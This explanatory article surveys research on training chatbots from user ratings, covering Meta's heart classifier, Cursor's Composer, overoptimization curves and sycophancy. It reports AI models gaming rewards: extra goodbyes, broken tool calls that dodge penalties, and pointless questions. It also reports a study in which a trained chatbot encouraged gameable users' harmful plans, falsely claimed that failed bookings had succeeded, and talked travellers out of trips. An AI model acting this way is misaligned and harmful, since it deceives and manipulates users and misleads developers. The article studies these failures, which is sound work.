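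The cause was in the training data. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. Users gave these hearts for the pleasant conversation that came before the goodbye. The classifier could not separate the effect of the conversation from that of the goodbye, and its preference for goodbyes correctly predicted hearts in past logs. But a model in training can say goodbye at any moment, whether or not a pleasant conversation came before it. Follow-up questions probably declined for the same reason, because they occur while a conversation is still going.

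Saying goodbye more often was also an inefficient way to get hearts. Per million messages, the version with the larger weight wrote about 20,800 more replies containing "bye" than the original and received about 280 more hearts, or about one for every 74 of those extra replies. Some of the additional hearts were presumably for the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues classify the version with the smaller weight as free of visible reward hacking, because it didn't repeat itself as glaringly as the other version. That seems generous, since its follow-up questions had already fallen by half. Its goodbyes also rose about 60 percent as much as the other version's, while its hearts rose only about a third as much.

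Hearts rose throughout, so the target metric didn't reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading conversations and counting phrases, a method they say does not scale. They had some reason to trust the classifier because its scores had closely tracked changes in hearts across ten earlier models, but Meta hadn't optimized those models for hearts. For future work, they suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness.

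### A second Meta team stops short of direct training

Meta also runs a service in which people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its developers trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs up and down, written feedback, and whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). They decided the classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

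They had met the same problem with thumbs-up, which users tended to give at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. Users also gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the clarifying question that came before it, so the classifier favored a long answer over a question. The rate of positive reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the reply. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

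The team kept two of the classifiers, for thumbs-up and for continuing, in a smaller role. These classifiers help rank candidate replies when the developers choose examples for the model to imitate. Most of the reward comes from trained annotators' preferences.

Before launching version 12 of the 15 it built, the team used two reward models to compare its replies with those of the previous version. The model trained on conversations with the public scored the new version higher 70.7 percent of the time, above the usual 50 to 65 percent. The model trained on conversations with internal testers scored it higher only 43.7 percent of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, people who used the service used it 2.9 percent less with version 12. Partly because of this result, the team now aims for a win rate of about 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as a warning.

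Version 12 also used many more emojis, which Nie and colleagues describe as part of what went wrong. Emojis can't be the whole explanation, because their use had already jumped in version 11, which raised the same usage measure by 18.2 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. So correcting the reward doesn't remove every side effect, and developers may also have to clean the conversations they train on.

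The A/B test revealed a problem with version 12 because people used it less. If a version had kept people chatting against their own interest, the test would have counted it as a success.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's agent, Composer, reads and edits the files in a programmer's project and runs commands. Like other coding models, it learns mostly from simulated tasks, in which software can check whether the code works. Simulations reproduce a computer much better than the person giving the instructions, so Cursor added training on real sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method.

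Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

The speed matters because feedback is most informative when it concerns the model in training, and an older version made different mistakes. Jackson and colleagues add that old data makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues tested fresh data at Meta by training two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Among active users, the copy trained on the newer prompts got 10.6 percent more use.

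In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor published no starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to say how noticeable the first two changes would be. The signals are better than hearts in one respect, because a programmer who keeps an edit has often had a chance to run it, though people also keep edits they haven't read.

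Cursor had used a similar method earlier on Tab, its autocomplete feature. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people otherwise worked as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Holding back a suggestion that is likely to fail is good behavior for autocomplete, but holding back became a problem with Composer.

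### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer works by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a command, and a call in the wrong format does nothing. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid calls from its training data. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

The training procedure could produce the broken calls without any intention on Composer's part, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Training makes attempts that score badly less likely. On a task where Composer usually failed, it therefore made most valid attempts less likely. Cursor discarded the attempts with broken calls, so training didn't make those less likely, and their share could grow as the share of valid attempts fell. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem, but they fixed it by keeping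 the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

The other failure involved asking clarifying questions, which is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and a clarifying question scores 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being good scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher. The same is true of any edit with less than a 50 percent chance of being good, even when the request is clear and the task is just hard.

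Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, as a good programmer does. But according to Jackson and colleagues, the reward's incentive to ask never reversed, so Composer gained by asking even when a question served no purpose. The share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized, though it hasn't published the new formula.

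Training changed how often both models asked questions, largely regardless of whether users needed them. Meta's chatbot asked half as many follow-up questions because users rarely gave a heart to a question, while Cursor's Composer asked too many because it was never penalized for asking.

### Do users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real programmers need working code. If the reward captures what they want, raising it improves the model, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that engineers can use to fix the training system.

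The weak point of this argument is its condition that the reward captures what users want. A hack is possible only where the reward fails to do this, and in those cases users' displeasure may not affect the reward. In the first of Cursor's cases, the company was discarding the relevant sessions. In the second, needless questions could annoy users without lowering the part of the reward that came from edits. Cursor found that problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, a figure its engineers had chosen to watch.

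Engineers can also catch hacks in simulation, without real users, as long as they monitor more than the score. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's engineers noticed during training on simulated tasks that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the command line and none of its other tools. They added rewards to correct habits like these. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking by a later model, Composer 2.5, on automatically generated tasks.

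Real users have their own reasons to complain or undo an edit, and they bring requests that no engineer thought to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. Some faults may therefore appear only with real users.

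User feedback is more useful the sooner users can see a failure. A programmer sees at once when a command fails, or when the model responds to a request for an edit with a pointless question. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

Some faults remain hidden even then, and a five-hour cycle can reinforce them as quickly as it corrects visible ones. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but stores passwords where other employees can read them. The edit stays in the code, so it counts as a success. If someone finds the problem two months later, Cursor could have released nearly 290 new versions by then, each trained on data that included successes of this kind.

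The argument is weakest for advice and companionship. Meta's users gave more hearts to the versions that kept saying goodbye. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude users who had taken up conspiracy theories mostly kept approving of the conversations. If a hack works by pleasing people, it appears in the logs as a good rating, so engineers have no reason to investigate.

### Training on what users write

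If a user writes that a report is too technical, a thumbs-down or a "dissatisfied" label records that the user was unhappy but not why. In 2026, two research groups tried to train models on the content of users' messages, and both compared the trained models with the untrained ones.

In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each complaint into rules, such as "use a non-technical news style", and rewrite the original answer to follow them. They then trained two small models to prefer the rewritten answers, using two standard methods on four kinds of task. In 10 of the 16 comparisons, the trained model scored below the untrained one. The largest drop was from 46.5 to 32.6, on tasks with long inputs and short answers. Simulated users had written most of the feedback, so real logs could give different results.

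The researchers think the model can't tell which feedback is reliable. A complaint that conflicts with what the model would have predicted may contain something new and valuable, or it may be a mistake or a personal quirk, and the log alone doesn't show which. They therefore group similar complaints and train the model directly only on groups where users' rules resemble the ones it would have predicted. For the other groups, they train a separate critic that suggests revisions to the model's draft. For both models, this combination scored higher than the untrained model on all four kinds of task, though responses took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average. Another drawback is that the model learns most directly from the feedback closest to what it would have predicted.

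Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had better results with a method that needs neither rules nor a score. They show the model the user's next message and compute how it would change the probability of each token in the original answer. Each token then receives the value

log p(token | conversation and next message) − log p(token | conversation)

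and training makes tokens with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. A token that becomes twice as likely gets about 0.69, and one that becomes half as likely gets −0.69. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint lowers the value of the extra words.

Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Two improved on all five benchmarks, which covered following instructions, writing, knowledge, and math and coding. A third rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a general test of answer quality but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard math and coding prompts, the only clear decline for any of the models. Training on real conversations can evidently improve a model without much damage to its other abilities.

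None of those benchmarks tests whether a model gives way to a user who is wrong. The method assumes that the model's answer is better once it has seen the user's reaction, which is plausible when the user points out a missed instruction. When the café owner typed that she only wanted help with the wording, the method would probably have made every word about her budget less likely.

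## How a signal that looks sound in the logs fails under pressure

Before training on a satisfaction signal, a developer can check whether it correlates with benefit to users in logged conversations. A strong correlation means the signal ranks answers like those in the logs fairly well. But training produces answers unlike those in the logs, and the correlation may not hold for them.

### A correlation of 0.92 that reverses

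Let q be the quality of an answer and a the amount of flattery in it. Users respond well to both, so the satisfaction signal is S = q + a. Flattery leaves users worse off, so the benefit to them is B = q − a. In the logs, quality and flattery are uncorrelated. Quality has a variance of 1, while flattery has a variance of only 0.04 because the current model flatters everyone about equally.

The covariance of S and B is then 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and each has a variance of 1.04, so their correlation is 0.96/1.04, or about 0.92. Few real satisfaction signals would correlate as strongly. Quality accounts for nearly all the differences in score between logged answers.

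Now the developer trains on S. The model is already fairly good, so training can raise quality by only 0.5, but it can raise flattery by 3. S then rises by 3.5 and the benefit falls by 2.5. Both formulas still hold, but flattery now accounts for most of the change in S, whereas it accounted for almost none of the variation in the logs. A rise of 3 is 15 times the standard deviation of flattery in the logs, so no user had ever received an answer this flattering. More logs of the same kind would only have made the estimate of 0.92 more precise.

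Training on the signal can still help. If quality improves first, the benefit rises by 0.5 before it starts to fall, and it returns to its starting level once flattery has also risen by 0.5. A developer who stopped before then would have a better model. But to know when to stop, the developer would need to know how far training can change quality and flattery and how each affects users, and the logs don't contain that information.

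### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the ratings. A reply with an unusually high rating is probably good, but it probably also got lucky. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the rating error a variance of 0.5, a reply that scores 3 points above average is on average only 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2 points better. Every inexact measure has this problem. With ordinary, bell-shaped noise, a higher score still means a better reply on average, so this failure by itself leads to disappointment more than harm.

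In extremal failure, optimization pushes the measure outside the range where the developer observed it. Suppose logged replies run from curt to friendly, and the friendly ones help more because people read them to the end. A classifier trained on those replies to score warmer ones higher may give an even higher score to a reply so effusive that the advice gets lost. The example with q and a is also an extremal failure, because the correlation held only while flattery stayed in a narrow range.

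Causal failure happens when a developer changes something that occurs alongside the benefit but doesn't cause it. Meta's goodbyes are an example, since adding a goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. More crudely, a developer can manipulate the measure itself. Making the thumbs-up button larger than the thumbs-down button would raise the approval rate without changing the answers.

In adversarial failure, someone whose aims differ from the developer's manipulates the signal. Users who want a more permissive chatbot could agree to press thumbs-down on every refusal, and a developer training on those ratings would make the chatbot more permissive. A model that learns to influence the person rating it can cause the same kind of failure.

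The distribution of a proxy's errors partly determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that errors with long tails, meaning occasional enormous ones, favor the harmful case. A satisfaction classifier with a small average error can therefore still be dangerous to train on if it wildly overrates a few rare kinds of reply, because training will steer the model toward those replies.

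### The overoptimization curves

Measuring how benefit changes as pressure increases takes many human judgments, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

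They optimized against the proxy using best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured how far the model's behavior had moved by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence itself, before taking the square root, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

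The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to each method and proxy. This β is different from the weight of the training penalty. Roughly, α reflects how much the proxy helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly its faults outweigh that help. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives the following gains.

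| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | Gain in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at a distance of 2 and falls to zero at 4. Picking the best of 16 answers already brings 90 percent of the peak gain, so a developer loses little by stopping well before the peak. Best-of-n would need 24 million answers to a prompt to reach 4, which nobody will generate, but reinforcement learning builds each step on the last and can move a model much further from where it began. The distances can't be compared across methods, though. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and it reached a higher peak.

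*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, to mean that a model ends up worse by the true measure than the one it started from. Nothing in the table counts as hacking by that definition, although every answer past the 147th does some damage.

Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that a penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping training early. The penalty limited how far the model drifted, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

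The main limitation is that the same gold model supplied the proxy's training labels and scored the results. The curves therefore show only what happens when a proxy departs from the labels it learned from. For a satisfaction classifier, that is the gap between predicted and actual thumbs ratings. The curves don't measure the further gap between actual ratings and benefit to users, so a model could still be gaining real thumbs-up while its users were already worse off. Meta's falling helpfulness score was measured at only two weights on hearts, too few to trace a curve.

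Collecting fresh labels helps with the first gap. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing returns.

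### What later work confirms and corrects

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with this approach, using GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula and a simple quadratic in d both fitted well, so the general shape is better established than either equation.

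Increasing selection pressure doesn't always affect true quality in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible courses for true quality as pressure increases: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising then falling, or falling then rising.

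They also state a theorem that methods like best-of-n produce at most one turning point, but it holds only when the relationship between score and quality is simple. Suppose the good answers are those in the bottom 30 percent by score and those between the 60th and 95th percentiles. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate is good falls from 65 percent with one candidate to 63 percent with two, rises to 70 percent with five, and drops close to zero with several hundred. A developer who tries a few levels of pressure therefore can't assume that the best of them is the only peak.

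A small fault in how a proxy scores its top answers can do a lot of damage. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that was exactly right except for the 5 percent of answers it scored highest, among which a higher score meant lower quality. Such a proxy would look excellent in logs. But when it picks the highest-scored of 50 candidate answers, the chance that its pick comes from the faulty 5 percent is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent.

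How far a developer can safely go also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain from M comparisons. Leaving aside how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the ceiling grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the data can't support further gains, and more pressure risks making things worse. The derivation assumes that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve and that their qualities are independent. In tests with a gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain fitted the predicted growth closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Growth this slow is discouraging. By the formula, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000,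 raise the ceiling by only about 40 percent.

A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better one to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing models, which a separate reference judge rated. But the judges that answered at once produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one of the reasoning judges, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

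The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge answered without reasoning, which could favor the judges that also didn't reason, and a small follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. Still, the drop from 803 to 501 happened with a judge that did well on fixed data, and developers would normally test a satisfaction classifier on fixed data before using it.

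### Choosing among versions is pressure too

Suppose a company builds ten candidate models and releases the one with the highest share of thumbs-up. Suppose also that, across candidates, this share and benefit to users are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The winner will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on thumbs-up but only 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 above it on benefit. The choice helps users, but only half as much as it would if thumbs-up tracked benefit perfectly. With 100 candidates, the figures are 2.51 and 1.25, so building ten times as many models adds about half a standard deviation of benefit.

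This is regressional failure, and it is mild because the candidates all vary in the same ordinary way. Now suppose one of the ten comes from an experiment that raised flattery by 3 and left quality unchanged. Its score, S = q + a, starts 3 points ahead, so it will usually win, although it is by far the worst for users.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. A model with a lead of that size would win about 57 percent of the votes against its rival.

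Rewriting a chatbot's instructions until a score improves is another form of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised one score from 23.1 to 80 percent. The score measured how well a model's stated reasons matched the desired ones. After the change, the model used the right vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

Past A/B tests are better evidence for choosing a proxy metric than a correlation in the logs. They measure the effects of changing the product, as a launch does, while the logs compare different users and conversations. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) therefore proposes choosing a proxy whose response to past changes closely matched that of the long-term outcome. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a check of this kind at Netflix covering 200 A/B tests. Predictions from the first 14 days were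 consistent with results after 63 days in 95 percent of cases, and 79 percent of the launches supported by the early data were the right decision.

One wrong launch in five may be tolerable for a video service. But the record covers only the kinds of change a company has already tried, and a model trained heavily on the proxy is a new kind of change. Flattery could also raise a chatbot's use over 63 days.

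### How preference training amplifies flattery

In the example with q and a, flattery grew by assumption. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences will make it grow. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. Ideal training with a drift penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t·r) and rescales, where r is the reward and t the strength of the push (one divided by the weight of the penalty). The change in the rate of agreement is then

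Cov(A, e^(t·r)) / E[e^(t·r)]

where A is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction, and both terms are computed over the starting model's own answers. Agreement grows exactly when it goes along with a high value of e^(t·r).

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction. The trained model agrees 40 percent of the time at t = 1, 65 percent at t = 2, and 83 percent at t = 3. A model that never agrees before training will still never agree afterward, because this training only reweights answers the model already gives.

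Under a weak push, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average. Under a strong push, extreme scores matter more. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 5. Agreement scores lower on average, so a weak push (t = 0.1) reduces its share from 20 to 19 percent. A strong push (t = 1) raises it to 59 percent. A pilot with a weak push could therefore show sycophancy falling, even though the full training run would increase it.

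The reward gap in turn comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction, across every pairing of the two. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, a positive average means that agreement earns more reward. This average can differ from a majority vote. If raters favored agreement 60 to 40 in nine pairings out of ten but rejected it 99 times out of 100 in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative.

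The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and real training has neither. To test whether real reward models score agreement higher than correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

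They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a misconception will favor answers that repeat it. Thumbs ratings in a chatbot nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Evidence on how much raters prefer validation is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more validating of two answers. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, so much of it came from people preferring agreement when it was warranted.

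The three datasets diverged when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The preference for validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 among the crowdworkers, and it reversed to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so it is the closest of the three to a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its result fits the conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

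Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against written grading criteria that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the figure shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

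Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the pretrained stage to release. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even the pretrained models shifted toward it, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable source. But when a user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from. Post-training includes imitation as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings caused all of the increase.

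A company can benefit from a sycophantic chatbot even when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on every topic as on the ones it advertises. The company fixes in advance how the chatbot turns its estimate into an answer, and users know this policy but not how reliable the chatbot is on the topic they ask about. If users check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to have the chatbot exaggerate, because a well-informed source would give bolder answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the best policy moves at least some answers toward what users already believe.

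Uneven checking would also distort ratings, which the model does not include. Suppose a fifth of answers are wrong, and users check half of the surprising ones and a tenth of the others, pressing thumbs-down whenever they find a mistake. Surprising answers then get a thumbs-down 10 percent of the time and unsurprising ones 2 percent, although both are equally accurate. An AI model trained to avoid thumbs-down would learn to tell people what they expect to hear.

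## When the model learns to influence the person giving the rating

Han and colleagues found that Meta's chatbot added extra goodbyes, which exploited a flaw in the heart classifier but didn't change what users believed. Users had no particular reason to like a pointless goodbye, so fresh ratings could have exposed the error.

A model can also raise its ratings by influencing the people who give them. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the café owner that landlords rarely ask new businesses for a deposit. She believes her budget is complete, so she is pleased and presses thumbs-up. A classifier that predicted her thumbs-up would be correct, and new ratings from people in her position would confirm its estimate. Feedback is gameable when a model can make it positive by harmful or deceptive means like this.

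Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would teach it to influence the person giving the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on a person, such as a change in values.

### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

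The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none was repeated during training.

A typical round began with a batch of 160 conversations. The simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. They ignored the other 140, much as a developer has to ignore conversations that nobody rated. They then trained the model to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single replies labeled good or bad, as thumbs data is.

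### What the model learned in four settings

In therapy conversations, simulated users described problems such as drinking, gambling or violent urges, and gave high ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do, so the model learned to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

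In the booking setting, the chatbot could use a tool to reserve flights, hotels, restaurants or event tickets. The tool kept returning an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

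In the advice setting, simulated users were unsure about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling online. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and the share of users who went ahead rose greatly.

When users asked about politics, the chatbot could infer their views from the question. It often agreed with users even before training, and by the end of training it agreed strongly with the most extreme users.

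Influence is clearest in the booking and advice settings. The chatbot led travelers to believe something false about their booking, and it changed what people seeking advice did, which then affected their ratings. Users in the other two settings already wanted approval, so the model only had to give it.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model had begun with almost none outside the advice setting. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

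### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

In those first experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Many people would rather hear a hard truth than get encouragement they will regret. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with both gameable and non-gameable users. The model saw short notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. These suggested that the gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and described the others as independent.

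Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, meaning they gave higher ratings when the model encouraged their harmful plans, the model learned to encourage those plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers hadn't told it to treat anyone differently, but other users gave lower ratings for encouragement, so the model could get the highest total only by telling the two groups apart.

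The model could learn to single out gameable users without being told they were gullible. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers think that calling someone gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

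Removing the notes didn't prevent targeting either. When the two groups' messages differed only slightly, the model had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but not after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation developed. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

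As with the distorting conversations on Claude.ai, an average score can hide this harm. Suppose 98 users in 100 rate a chatbot 8 out of 10 both before and after training, while the other two raise their rating from 4 to 9 because it now encourages them to gamble. The average rises from 7.92 to 8.02, which looks like a small improvement. Reading a sample may not help much, because someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. If only one conversation in 50 is about personal problems, and the harm occurs only in 2 percent of those, that chance rises to 98 percent.

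Paid annotators offer some protection against targeting because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses. When the user is the one rating the answer, the model has a great deal of information about the rater from the user's messages.

### Safety data and a filter

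The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the training data. General examples of good conduct may have little effect on how a model treats a few users it can recognize, because each round still rewards it for encouraging them.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried screening with a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was best in every case.

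In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than a lie, because a traveler who was falsely told they had a reservation will eventually find out, but one who was talked out of the trip may never suspect anything.

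The filtering model could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions explained that users couldn't see them and that hiding an error was a form of deception. It still passed many replies that changed the subject. The filter had removed one way of avoiding a bad rating, but users continued to mark the chatbot down for admitting the error, so it learned to change the subject instead.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. It had trained only on borderline replies that passed the filter, and it then produced worse ones. A developer who checked only the filtered training data would have underestimated how harmfully the model behaved.

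### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. The sycophancy benchmarks test, for instance, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, or judges a poem more favorably when the user says they like it. The toxicity benchmark has the model complete sentences and measures how offensive the results are.

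Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original. The tests don't trigger the harmful behavior because nothing in them suggests a vulnerable user, and a chatbot can encourage someone to gamble without using an offensive word. Adding safety data improved models' scores on these tests, but the harm in therapy conversations continued.

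The harmful behavior spread beyond the settings that had produced it. A model trained only to give advice on risky acts also lied consistently about bookings, so the tests missed a fairly general change. Having another model judge conversations like those used in training worked better than the tests for therapy and politics, where the harm was obvious, but often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

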